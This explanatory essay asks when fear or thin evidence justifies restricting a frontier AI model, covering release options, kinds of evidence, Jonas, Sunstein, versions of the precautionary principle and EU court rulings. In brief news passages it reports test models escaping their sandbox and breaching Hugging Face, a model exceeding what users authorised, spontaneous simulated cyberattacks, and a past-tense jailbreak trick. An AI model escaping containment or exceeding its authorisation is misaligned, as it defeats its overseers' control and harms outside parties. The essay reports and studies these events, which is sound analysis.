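# Restricting a capable AI system under uncertainty: fear, precaution and the weighing of stated against demonstrated risk

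## What is the decision, and what counts as stated or demonstrated risk?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models (programs that write text and computer code, answer expert questions and operate other software) have to decide who may use each new model, and for what. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this deployment decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. The decision is easy when tests find nothing alarming, but hard when the results worry the company's staff without establishing whether the model is too dangerous to release. Suppose a model due to launch in three weeks answers questions about dangerous pathogens better than its predecessor did, but nobody yet knows whether those answers would help an attacker more than a good library would.

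Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, testing could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Ruling out a danger means showing with enough confidence that a model is below some level of dangerous ability. Failing to do so does not show that the model is above that level. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. OpenAI chose differently in September 2026. The day before its annual developer conference, it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping within what users had authorised, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

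### The options

A restriction is any limit on who may use a model or what they may use it for, from blocking a few topics to not releasing the model at all. The table lists the options from loosest to strictest.

| Option | Who can still use the model | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads it | No |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone with an account, through the developer's servers | Yes, though answers already given stay with the users |
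| Restricted access | A vetted group | Yes, by widening or closing the group |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and automated agents | Yes, unless someone steals the model |
| No further training, or deletion | After a halt, whoever already had the existing version; after deletion, nobody | A halt, yes; a deletion, only by training again |

Open-weight release means publishing a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and retrain it on new examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined users will find others. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence prohibited military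 use of its open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

With general access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore monitor use for risky behaviour and close accounts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) contrasts this ability to monitor use with the case of downloadable models. Safeguards are built into the model and placed around it. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model's safeguards fail. Researchers have sometimes achieved this by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

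Restricted access means releasing a model only to a vetted group. Google did this with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which it withheld from the general public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can widen access later, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, which it first withheld because it was skilled at finding software bugs.

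Restricting a model to internal use does not fully contain it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that harm can arise even from a model that no outside customer uses. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that, in the summer of 2026, two models under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thieves could also copy an internal model's weights and strip its safeguards, as users of an open-weight model can.

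A developer can also stop training. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Deleting the weights goes further, because only a new training run could bring the model back. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

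The steps that are hardest to reverse are therefore at the two ends of the table. The steps in between let the developer change course when better evidence arrives, so a developer in doubt has good reason to begin there. That reason is weaker if a rival has already published a comparable model. The relevant measure is then marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including other AI models. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's R1, free for anyone to download, scored higher on general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Those benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so the comparison does not prove that Anthropic's caution was pointless. A small marginal risk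 does not by itself justify release, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a series of releases that each add a little risk can add up to a large increase.

### Two ways of being wrong

The developer chooses a row of the next table without knowing which column it is in.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Missed danger | People get a useful model |
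| Restricted | The restriction prevents harm | False alarm |

A missed danger means releasing a model that turns out to cause serious harm, and a false alarm means restricting one that would have been safe enough to release. A model that is safe enough may still carry some risk, as long as the amount is tolerable. Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. At present the developer mostly decides how much risk is tolerable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating the developer's judgment before release.

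Both errors are hard to see afterwards. Once a company restricts a model, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. An attack prevented by restricting a dangerous model leaves no victim or police file, and a chemist who would have found a better drug with the help of a safe enough model does not know that she missed anything. In either case, the public record shows only a restriction with no notable event after it, so people on both sides of the argument can cite it as support.

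Release yields more information, though less than one might expect, because some harms come late, are spread thinly over many people, or are hard to trace to any one model. A year without apparent harm after a release could mean that the model is safe, or that it is dangerous but no capable attacker has used it yet. Writing about open-weight models, Özcan and colleagues warn against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety.

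Governments face the same two errors, in what is called the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier international assessment's warning that measures taken early, on limited evidence, "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. Which error is better to risk depends partly on the loss each would cause, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the amount of reassuring evidence a developer needs from the ratio of those losses and the prior odds of danger.

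### Stated risk, demonstrated capability, demonstrated harm

People arguing about whether to release an AI system often fail to distinguish between stated risk, demonstrated capability and demonstrated harm. For example, a neighbour who says that the dog at number 12 is going to bite someone has stated a risk. If a trainer provokes the dog and it bites through a padded sleeve, the trainer has demonstrated a capability. If a witness sees the dog bite the postman, who then needs stitches, there is demonstrated harm.

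Stated risk is a danger that someone asserts without a result that others can check. The source may be a developer, an employee, an expert, a rival company, a government or the AI system itself. In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted by CBS News. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". His dismissal is also an assertion. The lack of a test doesn't make either remark false, but it leaves listeners with only the speaker's reasons and reputation to judge by.

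Demonstrated capability is something dangerous that testers have seen a system do. Demonstrated harm is damage in the world that investigators have traced to a system. The breach of Hugging Face counts as harm, even though it began in a test, because it hit a real company. "Demonstrated risk" covers both capability and harm, but a dangerous capability may not lead to harm. For example, a model may give accurate instructions for making a pathogen to someone who lacks the laboratory, materials or practical skill to follow them. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far such material barriers hold attackers back.

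### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about a model can be graded by how much of it outsiders can check and how close it comes to real events.

1. At the bottom is bare assertion. Someone says that the model is dangerous, or that it is fine, and offers nothing that others could repeat.

2. The developer's own test comes next. OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. There is now a result, but the company chose the test, ran it and decided how much of it to publish. Brundage and colleagues compare this to pupils checking their own homework, and note that the practice has a poor record in other industries.

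3. An independent test removes part of that worry. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a study of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations the model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two predecessors, as AFP reported. The attacks were real behaviour by the model, but their targets were simulated.

4. A controlled human trial measures uplift: how much a system improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with working without it. If, to take invented figures, 10 people in 100 complete the task unaided and 15 in 100 complete it with the model, the model has raised the success rate by half. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together, along with the statistical uncertainty. The separate scores matter because a model that does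 well by itself may add little in the hands of a novice who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Such trials also age quickly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) observes that their results apply to one model and soon become obsolete, and for that reason works from cheaper automated benchmarks.

5. A recorded incident stands at the top, since the harm has happened. Public databases collect such cases. *RiskLens* (2026), a tool that compares new AI products with past failures, draws on 2,034 of them. An incident proves that something can go wrong outside the laboratory. It does not tell anyone how often, and it concerns a system that people were already using, or at least running, rather than the one awaiting a decision.

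Different kinds of evidence can suggest different levels of risk for the same system. An unreleased model may have alarming results on an independent test but no recorded incidents. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because the public has never had the chance to misuse the model. Models can also do well on tests and still perform poorly in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

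The position on the ladder also varies by type of danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many incidents and strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. For catastrophic risks, it finds limited real-world exposure, with evidence mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Asking whether "the evidence" supports restricting a model is therefore too vague. A model's record on fraud might justify strict controls on fraud while its danger in biology remains almost unexamined.

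### Who watches the developer

Inside the company, a safety board or review panel usually weighs the results before a launch. Many developers have committed in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Under the framework Meta had in 2025, for example, the company would not release a system rated "high" and would stop developing one rated "critical".

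Government institutes such as the UK's run external tests on models, but the UK institute does so on a voluntary basis, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told reporters that such testing should not be left to developers alone and called for monitoring by independent, government-approved regulators.

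Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to go beyond testing the finished model by examining confidential records, interviewing staff and checking whether a company's safety claims are true. They distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither that level nor the one below it is feasible yet.

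Regulators, unlike the others, can compel companies to act. So far, much of what they require is disclosure. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to share information about risks in some cases, and some rules require a company to give its reasons for going ahead with a release. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary in early 2026, so the company that trained the model and set its launch date usually makes the decision too.

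## Is fear ever a good reason to restrict an AI system?

Anyone deciding whether to release a model will hear from people who fear it, and may fear it too. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much such fear should count. They developed most of their arguments about older dangers such as nuclear power, pollution and toxic chemicals.

### Jonas's case for fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a central place in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects stayed close in time and place, whereas modern technology can harm people not yet born and could even end human life. Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" to help people see such harms in advance. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, points out that the Greek root of "heuristic" means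 discovery, and that Jonas probably had this sense in mind as well as the everyday sense of a rough shortcut.

People discover what they value through fear. Jonas thought that they recognise an evil more readily than a good, and disagree about it less. A town's residents may argue for years about what would make it a good place to live, but few need persuading that poisoned water would make it a bad one. People also tend to notice that they care about something when they might lose it. A translator who imagines AI systems doing all her work may find that she values the work for more than the salary.

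However, people ordinarily fear harms that are close to them. A driver who has narrowly avoided a collision takes care at that junction afterwards, but nobody has had a near miss with a harm to strangers a century from now. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine distant harms vividly enough to be frightened by them. One objection is that a feeling can't be a duty, because nobody can feel afraid on command. Ferguson replies that people have some control over what they imagine and dwell on, and reads the duty as a duty to imagine distant harms and dwell on them.

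Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, writes that Jonas also favoured the prophecy of doom over the prophecy of hope when considering potential environmental and biotechnological problems. This preference helped lay the foundation for the precautionary principle.

Hans Jonas thought fear was an "extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, but not the last, because what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear. He thought the fear should be unselfish and come from reasoning as well as imagination. Someone who becomes alarmed after working out what a new model could do to strangers meets these conditions, while someone who shudders after watching a film about robots does not.

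Jonas's defence of "alarmists" is hard to accept as it stands. People prophesy doom to prevent it, and Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his view that it would be unjust to mock them later because things turned out less badly. That is fair to someone whose warning worked, but it also protects someone whose warning was mistaken, because the two cases look alike afterwards. A government that followed Jonas would still need a way to find out which of its fears had been wrong.

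The theory also has a political difficulty. Jonas considered whether averting an ecological crisis might require tyranny and a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told to citizens for the common good. Critics have called him an authoritarian for this. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as warnings meant to persuade people to change willingly while they still can. Even so, an official who exaggerates a danger for good motives gives the public a reason to doubt the next warning, which may be accurate.

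### How fear distorts judgements of risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against relying on fear. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. If he is right, a frightened public will demand restrictions to guard against very unlikely dangers, and politicians can exploit that fear to get the restrictions passed.

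His clearest evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). The researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, or one with some chance of losing $20. For the $20 loss, the median was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at 99%. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents.

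Sunstein then ran an experiment of his own with 83 law students, whom he assigned at random to four groups. Each student stated the most that he or she would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. These were the average answers:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
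|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

On the standard theory, people should pay at least ten times as much to remove a risk that is ten times as large. The average amount the students would pay rose by only 173% with the plain description and 81% with the gruesome one. This fits Sunstein's theory, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Even with the plain description, the students were far too insensitive to probability. Sunstein cites a similar result from an insurance study, in which people offered the same average premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. People therefore handle small probabilities badly even when nothing has frightened them, so calming the public would not by itself make its judgements proportionate to the risk.

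Later tests of the link with emotion have had mixed results. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a large project in 2018 failed to reproduce one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's findings, though that finding concerned attractive prizes, not shocks. In an experiment closer to the shock study, described in *Money does not stink*, people risked either a real unpleasant smell or a loss of money that they had judged equally bad. They were less sensitive to probability when the smell was at stake. The case for probability neglect is therefore stronger for unpleasant outcomes, which are the ones that matter here, than for pleasant ones.

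Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. For example, a frightened official may assume that withholding a model removes the danger, without checking whether an attacker could download a comparable one.

Dislike has a similar effect. Paul Slovic and other psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for the habit of judging a thing by one's overall feeling about it, which is easier than weighing the pros and cons. A person who dislikes a technology therefore tends to judge its risks high and its benefits low, although a very useful technology can also be very dangerous. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that this inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit grew stronger when people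 had to answer under time pressure.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated another of those experiments with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a text that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. People who had read only about high risks lowered their estimate of the benefits, and people who had read only about high benefits lowered their estimate of the risks. The one exception was that reading about low benefits did not raise the estimate of the risks. Efendic and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that feelings cause the pattern, because people may infer without any emotion that a product with serious drawbacks is a poor one.

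Someone who has just heard that a model is dangerous is in a poor position to estimate what the public would lose if the company withheld it. For the same reason, a developer who sees every day how useful the model is may underestimate its dangers.

### When is fear fitting?

Sunstein treats much public fear as a mistake about numbers. Some of his opponents reply that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" and care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people at risk consented to the risk, can control it and share it equally. Sunstein accepts some of this but doubts that it explains most disagreements between the public and experts. These concerns may explain more of the disagreement about AI than he allows. A person who fears a new model may be objecting that a company is exposing her to a danger she never accepted, and that objection does not depend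 on the danger being likely.

Several philosophers take the middle position that an emotion contains or closely involves a judgement, and so can be right or wrong. Ferguson draws on the reading of Aristotle by Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions can form part of the best sort of human judgement. Sabine Roeser observes that imagined cases generally move people less than what happens in front of them. On the middle position, a lack of fear can also be an error, for instance when the victims are too far away to picture.

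Philosophers call a fear "fitting" when it represents the danger correctly. A child's fear of monsters under the bed is unfitting because there are no monsters. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good to have. In Ferguson's example, a scuba diver in trouble panics. Her panic may be fitting, since she is in danger, but it makes her less likely to return safely to the surface. An inaccurate fear can also be useful. For example, an exaggerated fear of a model might lead its developer to repair a flaw that nobody had noticed.

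Fear of an AI system is fitting only if it is about something real. A particular model's ability to find flaws in banking software is specific enough for someone to check, but "AI" is too vague. The fear should also be in proportion to both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, though the experiments on probability neglect suggest that people often get this wrong. Finally, it should change with the evidence, because a fear that no test result could reduce is no longer about the model. Someone who was frightened by news of a cyberattack, and then learns that it took place in a simulation, should be less afraid of what the model has already done, though perhaps still afraid of what it could do.

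### Investigating, believing and restricting

Even a fitting fear may be a good reason for one step and a bad reason for another. In the earlier example, a model that gave worrying answers about pathogens is due to launch in three weeks. A biologist on the company's test team has read them and is frightened.

Her fear is a good reason to investigate. Aristotle wrote that fear makes people inclined to deliberate, and the philosopher Michael Brady argues that emotions prompt people to look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is accurate. The company could give the biologist two colleagues and a week to compare the model's answers with what a good library offers. If, to take invented figures, the check costs $100,000 and could prevent a loss of $1 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of preventing that loss is above 1 in 10,000. Her fear can be wrong most of the time and still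 be worth following up. But the company should not base all its investigations on fear, because people fear what they can picture, and an epidemic is easier to picture than ten thousand small frauds. It should schedule fraud tests even if nobody is worried about fraud.

Her fear is also evidence that the model is dangerous if she is more likely to be alarmed by dangerous models than by safe ones. Suppose she would be alarmed by 8 in 10 dangerous models and 2 in 10 safe ones. Her alarm is then four times as likely if the model is dangerous, and a manager who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to about 31%. A colleague who is alarmed by every new model gives the manager no information, however sincere he is. If a thousand people are afraid because they read the same article, their fear provides little more evidence than the article does.

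The biologist's fear is informative because she has read the answers and knows the subject. Once she has pointed out which answers alarm her and why, other biologists can judge them, and her fear adds little to what they find. It keeps some independent weight only if she has noticed something she can't yet put into words, as experienced people sometimes do. Even then, it makes sense to help her find out what it is. An employee may also have interests that colour what she reports.

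Suppose the company withholds the model and tells customers only that people were afraid of it. It could give the same reason for restricting any model that frightened anyone. That reason also does not help the company decide whether to block a few topics or withhold the model entirely, or what would have to change before the restriction could end. A trial showing that novices complete dangerous tasks more often with the model's help would identify the topics to block, and repeating the trial with better safeguards could show when to lift the restriction. But the company's reason would then be the trial results, and the restriction would be just as justified if nobody had been afraid.

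Jonas's followers could object that reasons of this kind often come too late. He valued fear partly because it "acts ahead of knowledge", and three weeks may be too short for a trial. The objection supports a delay, but the company can defend one without appealing to fear. It can say that the answers look worrying, that it does not yet know what they mean, that waiting would do little harm and that it cannot take back an answer once an attacker has it. Customers can dispute each of those claims. Sunstein himself allows that people may do well to focus on the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities at all. That argument also depends on what is known, and it weakens as the probabilities become clearer.

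Sunstein argues that if officials cannot talk the public out of a fear, regulation may be justified when the benefit of reducing the fear outweighs the burden of the regulation. Fear is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so on this view it counts as a harm in itself, even if the model is harmless. But the government would still need reasons beyond the fear, because it would have to show how much distress a restriction would relieve and what the model's users would lose. A restriction might also increase the fear, since people could take it as official confirmation that the model is dangerous.

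### Unfounded calm

If the manager in charge of the launch feels no fear, his calm proves no more than the biologist's alarm does, and it deserves the same questions. If he would be equally calm about a dangerous model, his calm is no evidence that this one is safe.

People can feel safe without good grounds in many ways. Sunstein says people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat small risks as zero. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. A company that has released five models without a disaster may likewise feel safer than it should. Success can have the same effect. Aristotle thought excessive fearlessness was typical of people who have, or believe they have,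 great prosperity, with wealth, strength and many friends.

An individual can often sensibly ignore a tiny risk, because nobody has time to worry about everything. The manager, however, is deciding for all the model's users at once. If the model exposed each of 200 million users to a 1 in 500,000 chance of serious injury, no single user would have much reason to worry, but about 400 of them would be seriously injured.

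## Is it right to restrict a system before it has done harm?

Unlike the manager in the last example, the developer of a new model usually doesn't know how likely an injury is, and the model has not yet hurt anyone. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced similar decisions for decades. Many follow the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proven the harm. Critics argue that restrictions should wait for evidence.

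In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro declared that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. In September 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his view that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A person could accept both statements, but they conflict when the possible harm is very large and the evidence for it is thin, as with the model that gave worrying answers about pathogens three weeks before its launch.

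### Weak and strong precaution

The Rio declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, which rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what to do. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes their demand that the burden of proof should fall on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

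In 2025, some companies released models without being able to rule out biological danger. They followed the weak version of the precautionary principle by adding safeguards against a harm that nobody had proven. The strong version would have required them to show before release that the models were safe enough, which their tests could not do.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires a developer to meet some threshold of evidence that its system is safe, and the dispute is over how high to set it. People often misread this as a demand for absolute proof. Requiring a company to show that its model is safe also gives it a reason to test the model, which it would have a reason to avoid if it could sell the model until somebody proved harm.

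People have objected to the weak version in practice, although Cass Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could. In 1965, when the US Congress was considering tobacco and public health, a cancer doctor told it to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Early warnings about asbestos met a similar response, and by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

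### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's *Precautions & nature* argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "condemns the very steps that it requires", because every regulation brings risks of its own. If a government banned all models whose developers could not show them to be safe, hospitals might lose a tool that catches prescription errors, and banks might lose help in finding software flaws before criminals do. The ban could therefore cause serious harm, and the government could not prove that it wouldn't. Anyone who applied the strong version consistently would have to reject the release, the ban and every option in between. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger and overlook others.

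Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds most of the usual replies inadequate. Some defenders of precaution would ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed minimum. Hopster reports that one philosopher calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". It is sensible, since nobody should act on every imaginable catastrophe. But if there is enough evidence for both the danger of the model and the danger of the ban, the contradiction remains.

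Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only by the danger that prompted it. On this view, if a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, the growth of resistant bacteria does not count against the prescription. Steel replies that nothing justifies leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision.

Other philosophers argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a regulator should worry more about the harm a product does than about the benefits people forgo. But regulating is also an act, and it can do harm too. The argument works better for a company that declines to launch its own model, because the company is only refraining from an act. It weakens again if the company withdraws a model that hospitals already depend on.

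Steel thinks precautions should be proportionate, meaning that their strength should match the plausibility and severity of the danger. Earlier defenders of precaution often said the same, but too vaguely to settle whether a precaution with dangers of its own should go ahead.

### Three careful versions

Two hypothetical models can serve as test cases. One is the model with the worrying answers about pathogens, which might help someone build a biological weapon. The other sorts job applications, and its developer suspects it ranks people with foreign-sounding names too low. Nobody has yet tested either suspicion.

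The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built *A core precautionary principle* (2006) around a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, so people can use it when they have none. As a general rule it is too timid. Between an option that pays 7 or 6 and one that pays 15 or 5, maximin gives up a possible 15 to improve the worst case by a single point. Gardiner therefore uses it only under four conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out as follows:

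1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are very insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

The pathogen model meets these conditions if the company plans to block only questions about pathogens while it investigates. Nobody knows how likely an attack is, mass death is unacceptable, the biologist's reading of the answers makes the danger realistic, and most users would hardly notice the block. If the company planned to withhold the whole model for a year, the conditions would not be met, because users care a great deal about what they would lose.

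Gardiner's principle does not apply to the hiring model, because its developer can find out how likely the harm is. The team could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name and count how often the model ranks the two differently. The company can therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and may well decide to run the test before the launch.

Maximin gives odd results when a restriction might not work. Suppose an attack counts as a loss of 100 and doing without the model as a loss of 10. The figures are made up, but the pattern comes from Sven Ove Hansson's example of a treatment that might save a dying lake.

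| | Withholding prevents an attack | No attack either way | An attack either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | −10 | −10 | −110 |
| Release | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The worst outcome of withholding is that the attack happens anyway, perhaps with a rival's model, and users also lose access to this one. Maximin therefore favours release, a strange result for a rule of caution. Some authors prefer another rule, minimax regret, which compares each option with the best choice in the same column and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Withholding falls short by at most 10 and releasing by up to 90, so minimax regret favours withholding. Gardiner's conditions exclude this case from his principle, because withholding does not guarantee an acceptable minimum if an attack may happen either way.

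Those conditions also limit the principle's usefulness. Steel objects that the conditions leave only easy cases, since almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that sacrifices little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner has captured people's intuitions even about his central cases, and instead offers several practices from navigation that cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

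Steel's version starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for failing to act on serious threats. For each decision, people then have to specify how much evidence of which harm would justify which precaution. The rule that justifies a precaution must not also count against it (consistency), and among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly (efficiency).

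Suppose the company making the pathogen model adopts a rule against taking any step that could plausibly lead to mass deaths. The rule counts against release. But if vaccine researchers show that the model could speed up their work in an epidemic, withholding it could also plausibly lead to mass deaths, so the rule counts against that too. The company can then require stronger evidence before applying the rule, or look for a narrower precaution, such as blocking pathogen questions from the public while giving vetted vaccine researchers full access. If several such arrangements satisfy the rule, the company should choose the one with the smallest overall drawbacks.

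Some evidence that the hiring model treats applicants unequally might justify returning the sorting to human recruiters until the test is complete. To be consistent, the company then has to compare the model with the recruiters, who may also rank foreign-sounding names too low. If they do, the company needs a different precaution, such as hiding the names from the model.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the strong version, including a demand for near-certainty about safety, but apply it only to ruin. They define ruin as irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. They would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops, but they regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively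 limited and better understood.

One argument for early restriction is that a small risk of ruin becomes large when people take it repeatedly. If a step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and people take it 10,000 times, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. After 50,000 repetitions it is over 99%. A developer may be right that one release carries very little risk, but if the whole industry reasons this way every time, ruin may still become likely. However, the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If better safeguards halved it with each release, the total would never exceed about 2 in 10,000.

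Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But withholding a model might also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for instance because the model could have helped to stop a pandemic. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses would not show which is better. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that some risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. AI models have no comparable record, however, so someone would still have to judge which of the two dangers was real.

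Their verdict on the pathogen model depends on the pathogen. A poison or a non-contagious disease could kill many people, but the harm would have limits. A contagious disease can spread worldwide, though most pandemics fall far short of ruin. If the model could plausibly help someone cause an outbreak from which humanity would not recover, the company would have to withhold it until nearly certain it was safe. Bias in hiring is not ruin, even if many employers use the same model and it rejects the same people everywhere.

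| | Suspected bioweapons uplift | Suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gardiner | Block pathogen questions, if that would prevent the harm | No verdict, because the company can measure the bias |
| Steel | Restrict, in a way that does not create a comparable danger | Restrict, if the alternative is less biased |
| Taleb and colleagues | Withhold if irreversible, worldwide harm is plausible; otherwise weigh costs and benefits | Weigh costs and benefits |

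The versions differ most over bias, where only Steel's supports a precautionary restriction. The others do not imply that the hiring model's victims matter less. These victims are easier to count and compensate, and discrimination law may protect them even if precaution does not justify a restriction.

### How European courts draw the line

Judges in the European Union have ruled on how much evidence a precaution needs. In 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass to people and make related medicines less effective. A scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which already had its own ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the EU ban in court, but the judges upheld it in 2002 in Pfizer Animal Health, case T-13/99. They held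 that authorities need not wait until a risk is fully apparent, but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk supported only by conjecture, or insist on zero risk.

The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2003 in Monsanto Agricoltura Italia (case C-236/01). Italy had suspended trade in foods made from certain types of genetically modified maize. The court held that a country may suspend a product provisionally while the science is incomplete, but that it must first assess the risk as fully as the circumstances allow, and the assessment must indicate that the measure is necessary.

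A government that restricted the pathogen model only because a biologist was frightened would probably fail this test. It would have a better case if several biologists had compared the model's answers with what a good library offers and listed the steps that only the model explained. These judgments limit what public authorities may impose on companies, so they do not bind a developer that withholds its own model. They still show that decision-makers can act before there is proof while refusing to act on speculation.

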